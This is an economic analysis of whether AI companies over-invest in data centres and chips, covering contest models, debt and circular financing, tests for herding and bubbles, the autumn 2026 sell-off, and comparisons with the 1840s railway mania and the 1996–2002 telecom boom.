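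Every firm would like to move early because doing so can discourage the others from spending. An announcement isn't enough if the firm can easily withdraw it. Buying land, ordering turbines and signing a ten-year power contract are more convincing. In this formula, the advantage disappears when there are only two equal firms, because neither can profitably push the other into spending less.

Shortages of chips and power give companies another reason to hurry. BIS warns that companies may sign long contracts to secure both, which would leave them more exposed if demand is lower than expected.

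A company that invests early decides with less information. If it waits a year, it learns what customers will pay and which chips work best, partly from its rivals' mistakes. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models when firms release AI whose safety is uncertain. It finds that an advantage to moving first can make them release too soon, but the chance to learn from a rival's experiment can make them wait too long. The same trade-off should apply to data centres, though this is an inference, since the model is about releasing AI.

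### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but if both defect, both end up worse off than if neither had.

In the basic contest, firms would gain from mutual restraint, but the best amount for each to spend depends on what its rival spends. For a prize of 100, a firm's best reply is to spend 25 if its rival spends 25, 16 if the rival spends 64, and nothing if the rival spends 100.

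A yes-or-no decision shows what would turn the race into a real prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a data centre costs 60 and the market for it is worth 100, which two builders would split evenly. The firm's profit is then:

| | Rival builds | Rival doesn't build |
|---|---|---|
| Firm builds | −10 | 40 |
| Firm doesn't build and has nothing to lose | 0 | 0 |
| Firm doesn't build and has a business worth 20 at risk | −20 | 0 |

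A firm with no existing business at risk should build only if its rival doesn't. This is the game of chicken, in which each driver wants the other to swerve, and the newsletter essay *A trillion-dollar game of corporate chicken* describes the AI race that way. But if a firm would lose an existing business worth 20 when only its rival builds, it should build whatever the rival does. If both firms are in that position, both build and each loses 10, though neither would have lost anything if both had stayed out.

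Large cloud companies look more like the firm with a business to protect. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) describes their capex as partly defensive, since a company that doesn't invest may lose corporate customers and partnerships with AI labs. It also gives a simple payback test, which is that each year's AI revenue should cover that year's share of the capex, the running costs and a return on the money invested. Chips that cost $100 billion to buy and $15 billion a year to run, and that last five years, would need to bring in $45 billion in their first year to give investors a 10% return. They would need to bring in about $58 billion if they lasted only three years.

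A company could meet that target entirely with revenue it would otherwise have lost to a rival. Its investment would then look sensible in its own accounts while adding nothing to the industry's total revenue.

Market size also affects whether companies expect to gain from winning. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled companies racing to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most mental work. In their model, a company expects to gain from building it if the market is below a critical size, but above that size companies race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. So the prisoner's dilemma describes some AI companies in some markets well, but it doesn't fit a lab that might go bankrupt by matching a richer rival.

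### The BIS model of the AI race

The most direct attempt to quantify this is *The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), an organisation that serves central banks. Its model combines a contest with the ways AI companies raise money, and is calibrated to company accounts and disclosed deals.

Firms compete for a few dominant positions in a market where the winners take most of the revenue. They commit capital before they know how productive AI will be. Each firm considers the revenue it might win but ignores how its spending reduces its rivals' chances, so together they invest too much. They can also rush to invest early to get a head start, and they can borrow or take money from their suppliers.

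If AI proves very productive, revenue covers the investment and the boom continues, but if revenue disappoints, debts and companies' stakes in one another turn a poor investment into a crisis.

#### Debt and forced sales

The companies' turn to borrowing makes them more fragile, because they have to pay their lenders on schedule, while a company that builds out of its profits can put up with several bad years. Eren (2026), in *Building AI on credit*, adds that some of the financing goes through complex arrangements that keep the obligations off the companies' balance sheets.

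Debt can force a company to sell its chips when their value falls. For example, a company might own chips worth $100 billion and owe $60 billion, with lenders who limit its debt to 60% of the chips' value. If the chips lose a fifth of their value, the limit falls to $48 billion. The company then owes $12 billion too much, but it has to sell $30 billion worth of chips to get back within the limit, because selling chips to repay debt also lowers the limit. If it had owed $30 billion at the start, it wouldn't have had to sell any.

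AI chips are specialised, and most of the companies that could use so many of them are other AI companies, which are probably short of money for the same reason. Prices therefore fall further, which forces other borrowers to sell. In Rungcharoenkitkul's model, the losses from these fire sales grow with debt.

Kshirsagar and Chen (2026), in *The AI Infrastructure Revenue Gap*, add that chips wear out or become obsolete too quickly for newcomers to build businesses on leftover ones, as newcomers did with telecom companies' longer-lived assets after 2001. The rents Oracle's older chips were earning in September suggest that chips have held their value better than that argument implies so far. But Oracle earned those rents during a shortage of computing, so they may not show what older chips would be worth in a fire sale caused by oversupply.

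#### Circular financing

In September 2025, Nvidia announced that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would fill new data centres with millions of Nvidia chips. This is the best-known case of circular financing, in which suppliers fund their own customers. Takshashila Institution's *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, as saying that "most of the money will go back to Nvidia". AMD, a rival chip maker, offered OpenAI rights to buy up to 160 million AMD shares as part of a deal to supply it with chips.

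Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a lab, which spends it all on the chip maker's products. If those chips cost $4 billion to make, the chip maker has given up $4 billion of real resources for a stake priced at $10 billion. It also reports $10 billion in sales. This can be a good bargain, but if the lab fails, the chip maker loses its stake and a major customer at the same time.

Such deals also weaken a normal check on spending. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that an ordinary venture investor presses a young company to keep its computing bill down. A cloud company that owns part of a lab and sells it computing earns more revenue when that bill rises, so it has a reason to tolerate spending that an outside investor would question.

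Firms also have respectable reasons for these deals. A supplier sees how heavily a customer uses its products and how fast the business is growing, so it may be a better judge of the customer than a bank. *Circular relationships among AI firms* (Frost, Kansal and colleagues, 2026) gives this explanation, along with the need to secure scarce inputs.

Among 1,246 AI firms, they found 972 investment relationships between AI firms from 2021 to 2025. Deals between firms that also traded with each other made up only 16.1% of AI-to-AI deals by number but 46.4% by value, so these circular deals were much larger on average than the rest. In most of them, the investor was the supplier.

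The 46.4% figure is generous because Frost and colleagues call a relationship circular if the two firms traded at any time in those five years, even if the investment didn't require them to. They also count the whole value of a funding round when only one of several investors traded with the company. Press totals are even less reliable. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) notes that the often-quoted "circular web" of more than $800 billion adds together commitments of very different strength, which can range from signed contracts to letters of intent.

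#### Contagion

Circular stakes can spread losses from one company to the next. If a lab can't pay its computing bill, its cloud provider loses revenue and has to write down its stake in the lab. The provider may then order fewer chips, which reduces the chip maker's sales at a time when its own stakes in other labs may be losing value.

Rungcharoenkitkul traces such chains through a network of financial ties and finds that one firm's failure can spread, especially when the network is concentrated around a few companies. The danger therefore depends on how concentrated the circular financing is, as well as on its total amount. A hundred small deals among many firms would probably be safer than three large ones that all depend on the same lab.

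### How much over-investment the model implies

*The AI investment race* puts AI investment at about 1.5 times the efficient level in a baseline it describes as conservative, and at about three times where demand is less elastic. Larger booms end in deeper busts, and committing early through debt and circular financing makes a bust more likely.

The five largest spenders plan to spend roughly $800 billion in 2026. If that were 1.5 times the efficient level, the efficient amount would be about $530 billion, still well above the $381 billion they spent in 2025. If it were three times the efficient level, the efficient amount would be about $270 billion, closer to their 2024 spending. This is only a rough illustration, because not all of the $800 billion is for AI, and the model covers the boom as a whole.

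BIS's annual report uses the model to compare a future in which AI earns its full expected revenue with one in which productivity falls 50% short and some of the financing unwinds. The scenarios cover total AI capex of $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion from 2025 to 2030. As competition pushes capex up, the sector has less revenue left after capex and debt payments, and the balance can turn negative in the bad scenarios.

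These estimates depend heavily on the assumption that companies are in a contest. A contest of this kind produces over-investment by design, so the calibration can show how much there would be if AI companies behave this way, but not whether they do. If AI turns out to have many profitable niches, or if the companies are mostly filling existing customer orders, the true figure could be much lower than 1.5.

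The elasticity of demand is almost as important, and nobody knows it well. Past prices show how much more people use a chatbot when it gets cheaper, but the big investments depend on demand for services that barely exist yet. The gap between 1.5 and three therefore shows the uncertainty better than either number alone. I think the model is good evidence that ordinary competition could cause substantial over-investment, but weak evidence of how much.

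Chia Der Jiun, who heads Singapore's central bank, suggested that the AI investment race might slow if someone wins it, or if investors lose confidence in it and demand higher returns, TechNode Global reported.

### What executives say about investing too little

In July 2024, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts that "the risk of under-investing is dramatically greater than the risk of over-investing". He reasoned that Alphabet could find other uses for any infrastructure it didn't need for AI.

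That reasoning would make sense even for a company without rivals. Suppose a company loses $3 for every unit of computing it is short and $1 for every unit it has to spare. It should keep building until there is a 75% chance that it has enough. It will then usually end up with too much, even though it made the right decision. Pichai's statement is compatible with a contest, since rivals make a shortage more expensive, but it isn't much evidence of one.

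Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, came closer to describing a contest in a Bloomberg interview the same month. He thought there was a meaningful chance that many companies were overbuilding, but said that "all the companies that are investing are making a rational decision", because the alternative was to be out of position for the most important technology of the next 10 to 15 years. The contest formula predicts this pattern, in which individually sensible choices add up to too much investment. In September 2025, Zuckerberg said that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that building too slowly was the greater risk. He worried that superintelligence might arrive before a slower company had built enough, which fits the motive to commit early.

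Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, sees more danger in buying too much computing than too little. Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* quotes a February 2026 podcast interview in which Amodei imagined buying computing on the assumption of $1 trillion in revenue and then earning only $800 billion. If that happened, he said, "there's no hedge on Earth that could stop me from going bankrupt". He reasons like a player in a game of chicken. Alphabet and Meta can cover the losses from a bad investment with advertising profits, while Anthropic has no older business to fall back on.

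In an information cascade, executives would treat a rival's budget as evidence that demand will be strong. None of these executives describes doing so, but that is only weak evidence against a cascade, because an executive who was copying competitors would be unlikely to tell shareholders. They were also justifying their own spending decisions, with Pichai and Zuckerberg defending large budgets and Amodei explaining a smaller one.

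### The case that companies invest too little

A large enough prize could justify the spending. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, projects AI capex of up to $4 trillion by 2030. In the basic contest, five firms together spend 80% of the prize, so they would spend $4 trillion if they valued the winning position at $5 trillion in today's money. An investor who expects AI to do a large part of the world's office work wouldn't find that valuation absurd. The size of the boom alone therefore doesn't prove that the companies have miscalculated.

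But spending that is worthwhile for a company may not be worthwhile for society. If spending doesn't change the size of the prize, a prize ten times as large leads to ten times as much waste. Society gains only from what the extra spending creates, such as better or earlier models, and not from a change in which company sells them.

The stronger objection is that users often get more out of a technology than they pay for it. In the example where five firms compete to sell computing, they invest $324 billion, more than three times the $100 billion that would be best for their combined profits. But if customers buy more only when the price falls to what the extra computing is worth to them, their total benefit is $40√X billion, twice what they pay. The best investment for companies and customers together is then $400 billion, so the five firms invest 19% too little for society.

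These numbers depend on the demand I assumed, but there is evidence that the gap between private and public benefit is usually large. William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that innovators had captured about 2% of the value of technological advances in the United States since the late 1940s. If AI is similar, companies could build more than is profitable for them and still leave undone projects that would benefit the public. But AI also imposes costs on the public. Its demand for power is already putting pressure on electricity prices, according to BIS, and people who never use AI pay those prices too.

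Estimates of over-investment depend on which benefits they count. BIS's annual report compares revenue with capex and debt payments, which leaves out any benefit that users don't pay for. Rungcharoenkitkul's multiples compare investment with the technology's social returns, which should include such benefits, so they depend on how large the model assumes those benefits to be. If users gain far more than they pay, the multiple should be lower than 1.5, and possibly below 1.

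*The AGI Windfall Mirage* predicts that cheap AI will greatly improve people's lives while the companies that paid for it earn poor returns. That could be good for the public but still hurt safety research at those companies, because benefits to users don't give a lab money to pay its researchers.

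## Whether AI companies are herding

Researchers have little direct evidence on whether the largest AI companies copy one another's investments. The companies raise their budgets at the same time, but they would also do that if they had the same customers or suppliers, or were competing for the same reward.

### Why parallel spending proves little

Suppose each of five companies changes its capex by aD + bR, where D is the extra capex that new demand would justify, R is the average change in the other four companies' capex, and a and b are the weights the company gives to each. If all five change their capex by the same amount, that amount is aD/(1 − b).

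If demand justifies an extra $10 billion each, companies that look only at demand (a = 1, b = 0) add $10 billion. Companies that give equal weight to demand and to their rivals' spending (a = b = ½) also add $10 billion, so the two groups' accounts would look identical. The economist Charles Manski named this the reflection problem in 1993, because someone who sees a person and their reflection move together can't tell from the movements alone which causes the other.

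The difference appears when one company changes its spending for a reason unrelated to demand. Suppose a tax break that only one company receives leads it to add $10 billion. Companies that look only at demand don't react. If the others instead give half the weight to rivals, each adds $2 billion, which is half the $4 billion average increase among its four rivals.

Even a reaction like this could come from either copying or racing. To separate them, a researcher would need to know whether the rivals had heard about the tax break:

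| Reason for parallel spending | Rivals know about the tax break | Rivals see only the bigger budget |
|---|---|---|
| Shared news about demand | No change | No change |
| Shared suppliers | A cut, if chips run short | A cut, if chips run short |
| Contest | A change, up or down | A change, up or down |
| Copying | No change | An increase |

Shared suppliers make herding hard to identify. Nvidia's four largest customers now provide 61% of its revenue, up from about 36% a year earlier, according to TIKR's *The Earnings Story Ends “If the Hyperscalers Pull Back”* (2026). If Nvidia ships a new chip late, those customers' capex will dip and recover together even if each ignores the others.

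AI companies rarely provide a clean test of herding. Microsoft's supply-related cut in October comes close, but it was only about 3% of its planned spending, and late suppliers may have delayed rivals too. Herding is also hard to detect because the companies announce their plans at almost the same time. Fortune (2026) reported that Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft all told investors on April 29 that they would spend billions more. None of them could have been responding to what the other two announced that evening.

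*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds no jump in Apple's ratio of capex to revenue comparable to those of its peers. Apple had plenty of money and heard the same news about AI, but it doesn't rent out computing, so it had no cloud customers to serve and no cloud business to defend. Its restraint is therefore more consistent with spending driven by demand or rivalry than with a general rush to copy.

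*The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (2026) compares a wider group of firms by their exposure to AI in September 2025. Over the following quarters, firms that were one standard deviation more exposed had about 9.6% higher capex, controlling for spending the year before. Shared news about AI would produce this pattern, since it should matter most to the most exposed firms, but so would copying, since those firms probably also watch one another most closely.

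### How investors react to capex plans

Reputational herding requires some penalty for acting differently from peers. If shareholders punished companies that spent less than others, managers would have a good reason to keep up.

*AI capex guidance and stock returns*, a bachelor's thesis from Aalto University, looked at how shareholders reacted to the capital expenditure (capex) plans of five large US technology companies from 2019 to 2025. It measured abnormal returns, meaning share-price changes beyond what the market's overall movement would predict. Companies that lowered their capex plans had higher abnormal returns than those whose plans were flat or unclear. Raising them made no robust difference to returns once the thesis controlled for earnings surprises.

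So these investors don't seem to have punished restraint. But managers choose when to cut, and they may do it when they expect investors to approve. The thesis also links a company's plans to its own share price, so it doesn't show whether its rivals changed their plans in response.

Investors' reactions in 2026 were mixed. After the April 29 announcements, Meta's shares fell more than 6%, Alphabet's rose almost 7% and Microsoft's barely moved. TIKR noted that Alphabet's shares fell 7% when it raised its spending plan again in July, even though its cloud revenue had grown 82%. A manager who wanted only to please shareholders couldn't have concluded from these reactions that spending more was safe. Managers may still care how they look to engineers, customers and other chief executives.

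### What happens when firms learn about their rivals

The best causal evidence comes from ordinary firms that mostly buy AI. *Innovation without borders?*, by Baumann, Cullen and colleagues, describes an experiment with 3,316 firms in twelve European Union countries in late 2025. Each firm guessed what share of similar firms had invested in AI, and the researchers then told a random half the true figures.

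On average, firms had underestimated the share in their own country by 14 percentage points. Those told the actual share planned to devote 10.13% of their investment over the next year to AI, compared with 8.33% for the others. Because the firms that got this information were chosen at random, shared news or suppliers can't explain the difference.

Baumann and colleagues estimate that when a firm expects one percentage point more of its domestic peers to invest in AI, it raises AI's share of its own planned investment by 0.57 points. Expectations about foreign firms had no significant effect. The response to domestic peers was stronger in less concentrated markets, which suggests that firms were partly trying to keep up with competitors and not only learning from them.

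An earlier experiment found less evidence of herding in AI. In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) gave Italian firms information about their competitors' use of advanced technologies. The sample was roughly 3,000 firms, according to the Harvard Business School AI Institute. When firms expected the share of competitors adopting such technologies to be one percentage point higher, their own planned use of robotics rose by 0.735 points. Their plans for AI did not change significantly, although the experiment couldn't rule out a modest effect.

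These experiments measured what firms planned to do, and those firms knew little about their rivals. The European result shows that learning about rivals can cause firms to invest in AI, but the size of the effect is probably a poor estimate for five very large companies that already know one another's budgets.

Masi, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *AI skill herding and capital investment*, studied firms that copy their rivals' AI hiring, measuring how closely firms' AI job advertisements matched those of their peers. In their example, a firm attracts $1 million a year in equity investment. If it has strong technical staff and is near a centre of AI expertise, herding brings in about $630,000 more. If it is near such a centre but lacks the staff, herding costs it about $510,000.

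This is evidence on whether imitation pays, but it doesn't show that the firms were imitating anyone. Firms that all want to use the same new software would post similar job advertisements without reading one another's. *Herding Toward AI* (Godoy, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), apparently part of the same project, also reports the $630,000 figure, but from data on employees' skills. Masi and colleagues get it from job advertisements and find no such benefit in the employee data. Because of this discrepancy, the figure isn't reliable enough to support a strong conclusion.

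### What companies would have to believe

Wachter and Wachter get their estimate of a 2.7-fold jump in AI productivity from a short calculation. The five companies spent $155 billion in 2022. If a quarter of AI capital wears out each year, that was enough to maintain a stock worth $620 billion. Now suppose AI productivity jumps by a factor m. In the model, companies then want m times as much capital. They build it in the first year, 2024, and replace what wears out in the three years after that. Measured in multiples of the original stock, they spend

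0.25 + (m − 1) + 3 × 0.25m.

Actual and forecast spending from 2024 to 2027 totals $2,452 billion, or 3.95 times the original stock, which gives m ≈ 2.7. Almost half of that is an estimate for 2027, for which no company had issued formal guidance.

Because the method assumes that companies maximise their value, it can't detect herding. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that a bubble or a winner-take-all race could produce the same capex. The error could be large. If companies have been investing 1.5 times the efficient amount, as in the BIS baseline, the formula gives about a 1.9-fold productivity gain. If they have been investing three times the efficient amount, it gives only about a 1.2-fold gain.

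Wachter and Wachter also repeat the calculation for each company, as if each expected to be the only survivor. The factor is 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle. Much of this spread probably comes from differences in 2022 spending, since Amazon's included many warehouses and Oracle's was tiny. The spread therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the companies were acting on different news about productivity.

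### Tests for a bubble

A share price contains a bubble when it is higher than the company's expected future earnings can justify. A bubble is different from herding in capital spending, but each can reinforce the other, because high share prices make it easier to raise money and may persuade managers that rivals' spending is sound.

*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* proposes combining five kinds of evidence: exposure to AI, valuations, price patterns, hype, and whether capex pays for itself. It concludes that AI is "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics", and that privately held labs and speculative data centres are riskier than the big profitable suppliers. But it runs none of the statistical tests it recommends, so its conclusion is an informed interpretation of other people's evidence.

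Two other studies from 2026 did run tests, both for explosive growth, in which a price rises at an accelerating rate. Prices would rise this way if buyers paid more mainly because they expected later buyers to pay even more. *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that a useful new technology can produce the same pattern. In simulated markets with a technology boom and no bubble, the standard test wrongly found a bubble 93% to 100% of the time.

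One way to test for a bubble is to predict share prices from productivity, patents and investment in information technology, and then test the part of the prices that the prediction doesn't explain. For the Nasdaq index in the AI boom up to December 2025, the test statistic was −0.28, far below the 1.81 needed for even weak evidence of a bubble. For the dot-com boom it was 1.95, just above the 1.92 needed.

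This method could miss a bubble that herding had helped to create. If companies herd into data centres, their spending counts as investment in information technology, which raises the method's estimate of the justified share price. Chen and colleagues checked for this by leaving that investment out, and still found no AI bubble. But without that investment, the test didn't detect the dot-com bubble either, so the check may be too weak to detect a real one.

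*Is There an AI Bubble?* (Sarkar and Wells, 2026) tested individual companies for bubbles using a method that allows for changes in share-price volatility. An older test found bubbles in 11 of 12 technology and chip stocks between 2022 and 2026. The paper's test found bubbles in six: Alphabet, Nvidia, TSMC, Broadcom, Palantir and Micron. It found no sustained bubble in Microsoft, Amazon, Meta or the Nasdaq index.

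Sarkar and Wells don't subtract the effect of better technology, so some of the six stocks may just have had fast-growing profits. They also set the threshold at a level that about one in ten bubble-free stocks would cross, so one of the six could easily be a false alarm.

Three of the four largest spenders thus expanded rapidly without a sustained bubble in their own shares. This makes it unlikely that inflated share prices alone drove the investment. The companies could still have copied one another's budgets, but neither study measured whether they did.

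### Revenue and the cost of the build-out

*The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI* (Storm, 2025) argues that the AI boom is a bubble and will burst. Storm predicts that revenue will never cover the roughly $5 trillion of investment planned for 2026–2030, and that companies will borrow heavily to buy chips that become obsolete within two or three years. Storm also expects shortages of workers, equipment and grid connections to delay construction, and AI to remain too unreliable for important work however large the models become.

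Storm's last argument, that larger models were already bringing diminishing returns, has held up worst, because AI systems now do much longer and harder work than they did then.

Storm also blames a fear of missing out, which is close to herding. Goldman Sachs, for example, set up a team to finance AI infrastructure days after its chief executive voiced concerns about the market. This could be reputational herding, but a bank can also earn fees from projects it would hesitate to own.

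The argument about revenue is more serious. Kshirsagar and Chen cite an estimate by the consultancy Bain that in 2030 AI companies will fall $800 billion short of the annual revenue they need to fund their capex. They raise this to more than $1.5 trillion by assuming that chips last one to three years, instead of the five or six years in company accounts. The rents on Oracle's older chips suggest that this assumed lifespan is too short, at least while computing is scarce.

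The best evidence for real demand is what customers pay the labs. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times the $1.4 billion of a year earlier, according to a securities filing that Fortune covered in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. Growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, so quarterly revenue rose by roughly $7 billion and then by $5 billion. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's revenue growth rate was stagnating, so some of Anthropic's gains may have come at OpenAI's expense.

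Anthropic also made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term contracts for computing. These contracts support the hyperscalers' claim that computing is scarce, since a company would be unlikely to choose them if it could easily get cheaper capacity.

At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic earns $68 billion a year, less than a tenth of what the five largest spenders plan to invest in 2026. This comparison overstates the gap, because the investment should bring in revenue for several years and much of the new capacity will serve customers other than Anthropic.

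The hyperscalers' own AI revenue is weaker evidence, because some of it began as their money through circular financing. According to *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, the cycle can also reinforce itself, since a lab's rising training costs help justify a higher valuation in its next funding round. Payments from a lab's customers are less circular, though some of those customers are start-ups spending investors' money.

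Orders for future computing also depend on the labs' optimism. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, equal to 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Wachter and Wachter base their estimate of Amazon's 2027 capex partly on commitments from Anthropic and OpenAI. A hyperscaler with signed contracts may therefore still be relying on a lab's forecast of its own growth.

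### The sell-off of autumn 2026

Investors became much less confident in the autumn. On November 5 the Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5%, to about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. The PHLX index of chip companies lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*. The Nasdaq fell again on December 4 and closed slightly below its November 5 level, Xinhua reported in *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens*.

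The falls in share prices show that investors were less willing to pay for future AI profits, but not that companies had herded. In *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, Reuters described worries about financing and returns, and about whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. An election result can lower the value of even a well-planned data centre. Falling share prices also do not amount to a bust on their own.

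The companies' October plans came before the worst of the sell-off, so their next plans will be an unusual test of whether they are herding. If a company with full order books and no need to borrow cuts its capex, it is probably following investors or rivals. A cut by Oracle would be harder to interpret, because Oracle depends on outside funding, which may have become more expensive.

### How much of the boom each explanation can carry

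Shared expectations of demand, which may be wrong, probably account for more than half of the spending planned for 2026. Anthropic's revenue, the rents on old chips and the high price of short-term computing would be hard to explain if the companies were mainly imitating one another.

Rivalry probably accounts for most of the rest. In the BIS baseline, about a third of the spending would be above the efficient level, and Zuckerberg has described the fear of being left behind. Apple's restraint is also consistent with this explanation, since it had no cloud business to lose.

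Copying has the least support. The European experiment makes it plausible that some copying happens, but there is no clear case of a hyperscaler raising its budget because it took a rival's budget as evidence or as cover. Copying probably accounts for at most a tenth of the boom, and its share could be close to zero. These proportions are judgements and could change if the companies' next plans follow share prices more closely than orders.

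The companies could all stop investing at once even if none of them were copying each other. Several hyperscalers depend on orders from the same few labs, and if those labs grow more slowly than expected, the hyperscalers will all find they have built too much.

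## What happened in the railway, telecom and dot-com booms

Whole industries have stopped investing at once before. The Bank for International Settlements' 2026 annual report compared the AI boom to earlier booms in canals, railroads and the internet, which it said "ended with an eventual reversal in investment, inducing economy-wide recessions" (quoted in Axios, *The AI boom's historical warning*, 2026).

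Britain's railway mania of the 1840s and the American telecom and dot-com boom of 1996 to 2002 are especially useful comparisons because they offer some evidence of what happens to safety and research spending when an industry builds too much. Railways needed safety equipment, and telecom companies paid for famous research laboratories.

### British railways in the 1840s

In 1843 Britain was recovering from a long depression, interest rates were low, and railways had cut their fares and were filling their trains. *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (Campbell, 2012) reports that passenger receipts on the ten largest lines rose 41% between 1843 and 1846, while their mileage grew only 25%. Promoters set up more than a thousand new railway companies.

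A railway company needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell. Parliament approved 91 miles of new line in 1843 and 4,538 miles in 1846. The table shows what followed, with figures from Odlyzko's *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (2010).

| Year | Railway investment (£ million) | Share of GDP | Miles open | Revenue per mile (£) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 4.8 | 1.0% | 2,044 | 2,202 |
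| 1844 | 5.0 | 1.0% | 2,148 | 2,328 |
| 1845 | 13.1 | 2.4% | 2,441 | 2,499 |
| 1846 | 30.0 | 5.2% | 3,036 | 2,470 |
| 1847 | 43.9 | 7.3% | 3,945 | 2,129 |
| 1848 | 33.1 | 5.7% | 5,345 | 1,833 |
| 1849 | 24.8 | 4.2% | 6,032 | 1,890 |
| 1850 | 13.1 | 2.5% | 6,621 | 1,918 |

The peak of 7.3% of GDP was more than twice what Britain was spending on its military, and about three times the share of US GDP that the five largest AI spenders plan to invest in 2026.

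Nearly all the money came from individuals. An investor paid a 10% deposit and had to pay the rest when the company called for it, so someone with £200 could sign up for £2,000 of shares and owe the other £1,800. This worked like borrowing, except that no bank had checked whether the investor could pay.

British railway shares peaked in August 1845 and had lost 66% of their value by April 1850, according to the index in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012). But investment kept rising for two years after shares began to fall. Even in 1850 the companies spent as much as they had in 1845, because finishing a half-built line for a small return was better than abandoning it.

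By the early 1850s the companies had built only about 4,000 of the miles of railway that Parliament had approved, as Odlyzko notes in a later paper, *Charles Mackay's own extraordinary popular delusions and the Railway Mania* (2012). Those miles gave Britain the best transport network in the world but were a poor investment. Investors had hoped for profits of 10% a year, but in 1850 the railways' revenue was only 5.2% of the capital invested, before deducting running costs.

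Britain could probably have had most of the benefit of its railway boom for less money, because some of the new lines duplicated others. People who defend bubbles often say that Britain at least got its railways. In *Are bubbles good, actually?*, Harford (2025) put this to Odlyzko and the historians William Quinn and John Turner, who were less positive.

### Why experienced investors got it wrong

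Campbell and Turner examined Parliament's lists of the people who had signed up for new railway shares. Merchants had pledged 30.7% of the capital. Women and clergymen had pledged just 1.2%, although satirists at the time blamed the boom on widows and clergymen who knew nothing about business. Nearly half of the capital came from 3,248 people who had invested both early in the boom and near its peak.

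These lists understate the role of small investors. The peak-year list left out anyone who pledged less than £2,000 to a railway, and people on either list could have sold their shares to someone less experienced. Still, the boom clearly didn't need amateurs to get started.

Campbell compared the share prices of railways and other companies in each of 417 weeks. Railway shares looked overpriced in 80 of those weeks, but not after allowing for how much their dividends grew over the next few years. Investors seem to have forecast the near future fairly well but to have had little idea what would come after it.

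Competition from all the new lines followed. Between 1847 and 1850, receipts at the ten largest railways rose 44%, but their mileage rose 110%. This looks like the competition neglect that Greenwood and Hanson found among shipowners.

Odlyzko judges the investors of the 1840s more harshly than Campbell does, arguing that they had trustworthy figures showing there wouldn't be enough traffic and ignored them for years. One reason was the misleading precedent of the 1830s railway mania. Investors put about £70 million into railways during that mania. It also ended in a crash, but Odlyzko shows in *This time is different* (2010) that those who held on eventually earned more than they would have on government bonds. People who remembered this had some reason to dismiss the later warnings.

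Share prices crashed in both the railway mania of the 1830s and the next railway boom, but good returns followed the first crash and terrible returns followed the second. This is a reason not to treat the fall in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 as strong evidence about the eventual returns on AI investment.

### Telecom and dot-com companies, 1996–2002

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 opened America's local phone markets to new companies just as the internet was taking off and engineers were learning to send far more data down each optical fibre. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003), in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications*, date the boom from 1997 and the bust from 2000. They argue that neither can be understood without these changes in technology and regulation, which made the industry's future very hard to forecast.

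Capital spending by listed telecom service companies rose from $47 billion in 1995 to $121 billion in 2000, according to *Boom, bang, bust in technology investments* by the World Bank's WDR 2026 team. Slok's *The AI Capex Boom Is Building Twice as Fast as the Housing Boom* (2026) puts the peak at 1.2% of GDP, while some other estimates put it at 1.5%.

Telecom companies borrowed much of this money, some of it from their own suppliers, and owed about $1 trillion by the time of the crash. Lucent, the largest American maker of telephone equipment, offered its customers $8.1 billion in financing, equal to 24% of its revenue, according to Kshirsagar's *Lifespan of AI Chips*. Forty-seven of the new local phone companies went bankrupt between 2000 and 2003, and Lucent wrote off $3.5 billion in loans to customers.

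Kshirsagar calculates that Nvidia's investments and financing commitments had reached 67% of its revenue by late 2025, nearly three times Lucent's figure. But most of that total was presumably the $100 billion Nvidia had said it might invest in OpenAI. Nvidia could still scale back that investment, which made it less dangerous than a loan already made.

Internet start-ups, known as dot-com companies, raised money mainly by selling shares. The Nasdaq index, which included many of them, fell 78% between March 2000 and October 2002, and new companies then found it much harder to sell shares.

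#### The fibre glut

The Dallas Fed reported that telecom companies laid $90 billion worth of fibre-optic cable between 1997 and 2001. In *What caused the telecom crash*, Odlyzko estimates that the fibre in America's long-distance networks grew fivefold over about the same period, while new equipment let each fibre carry 100 times as much. Capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, but demand grew only about fourfold.

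The figure for demand is easy to check. At the end of 1997, phone calls used 45% of long-distance bandwidth and were growing 10% a year. Private business lines used another 45% and were growing 40% a year. The internet used the remaining 10% and was doubling every year. After four years at those rates, 100 units of demand would become about 66 + 173 + 160 = 399, almost exactly four times as much.

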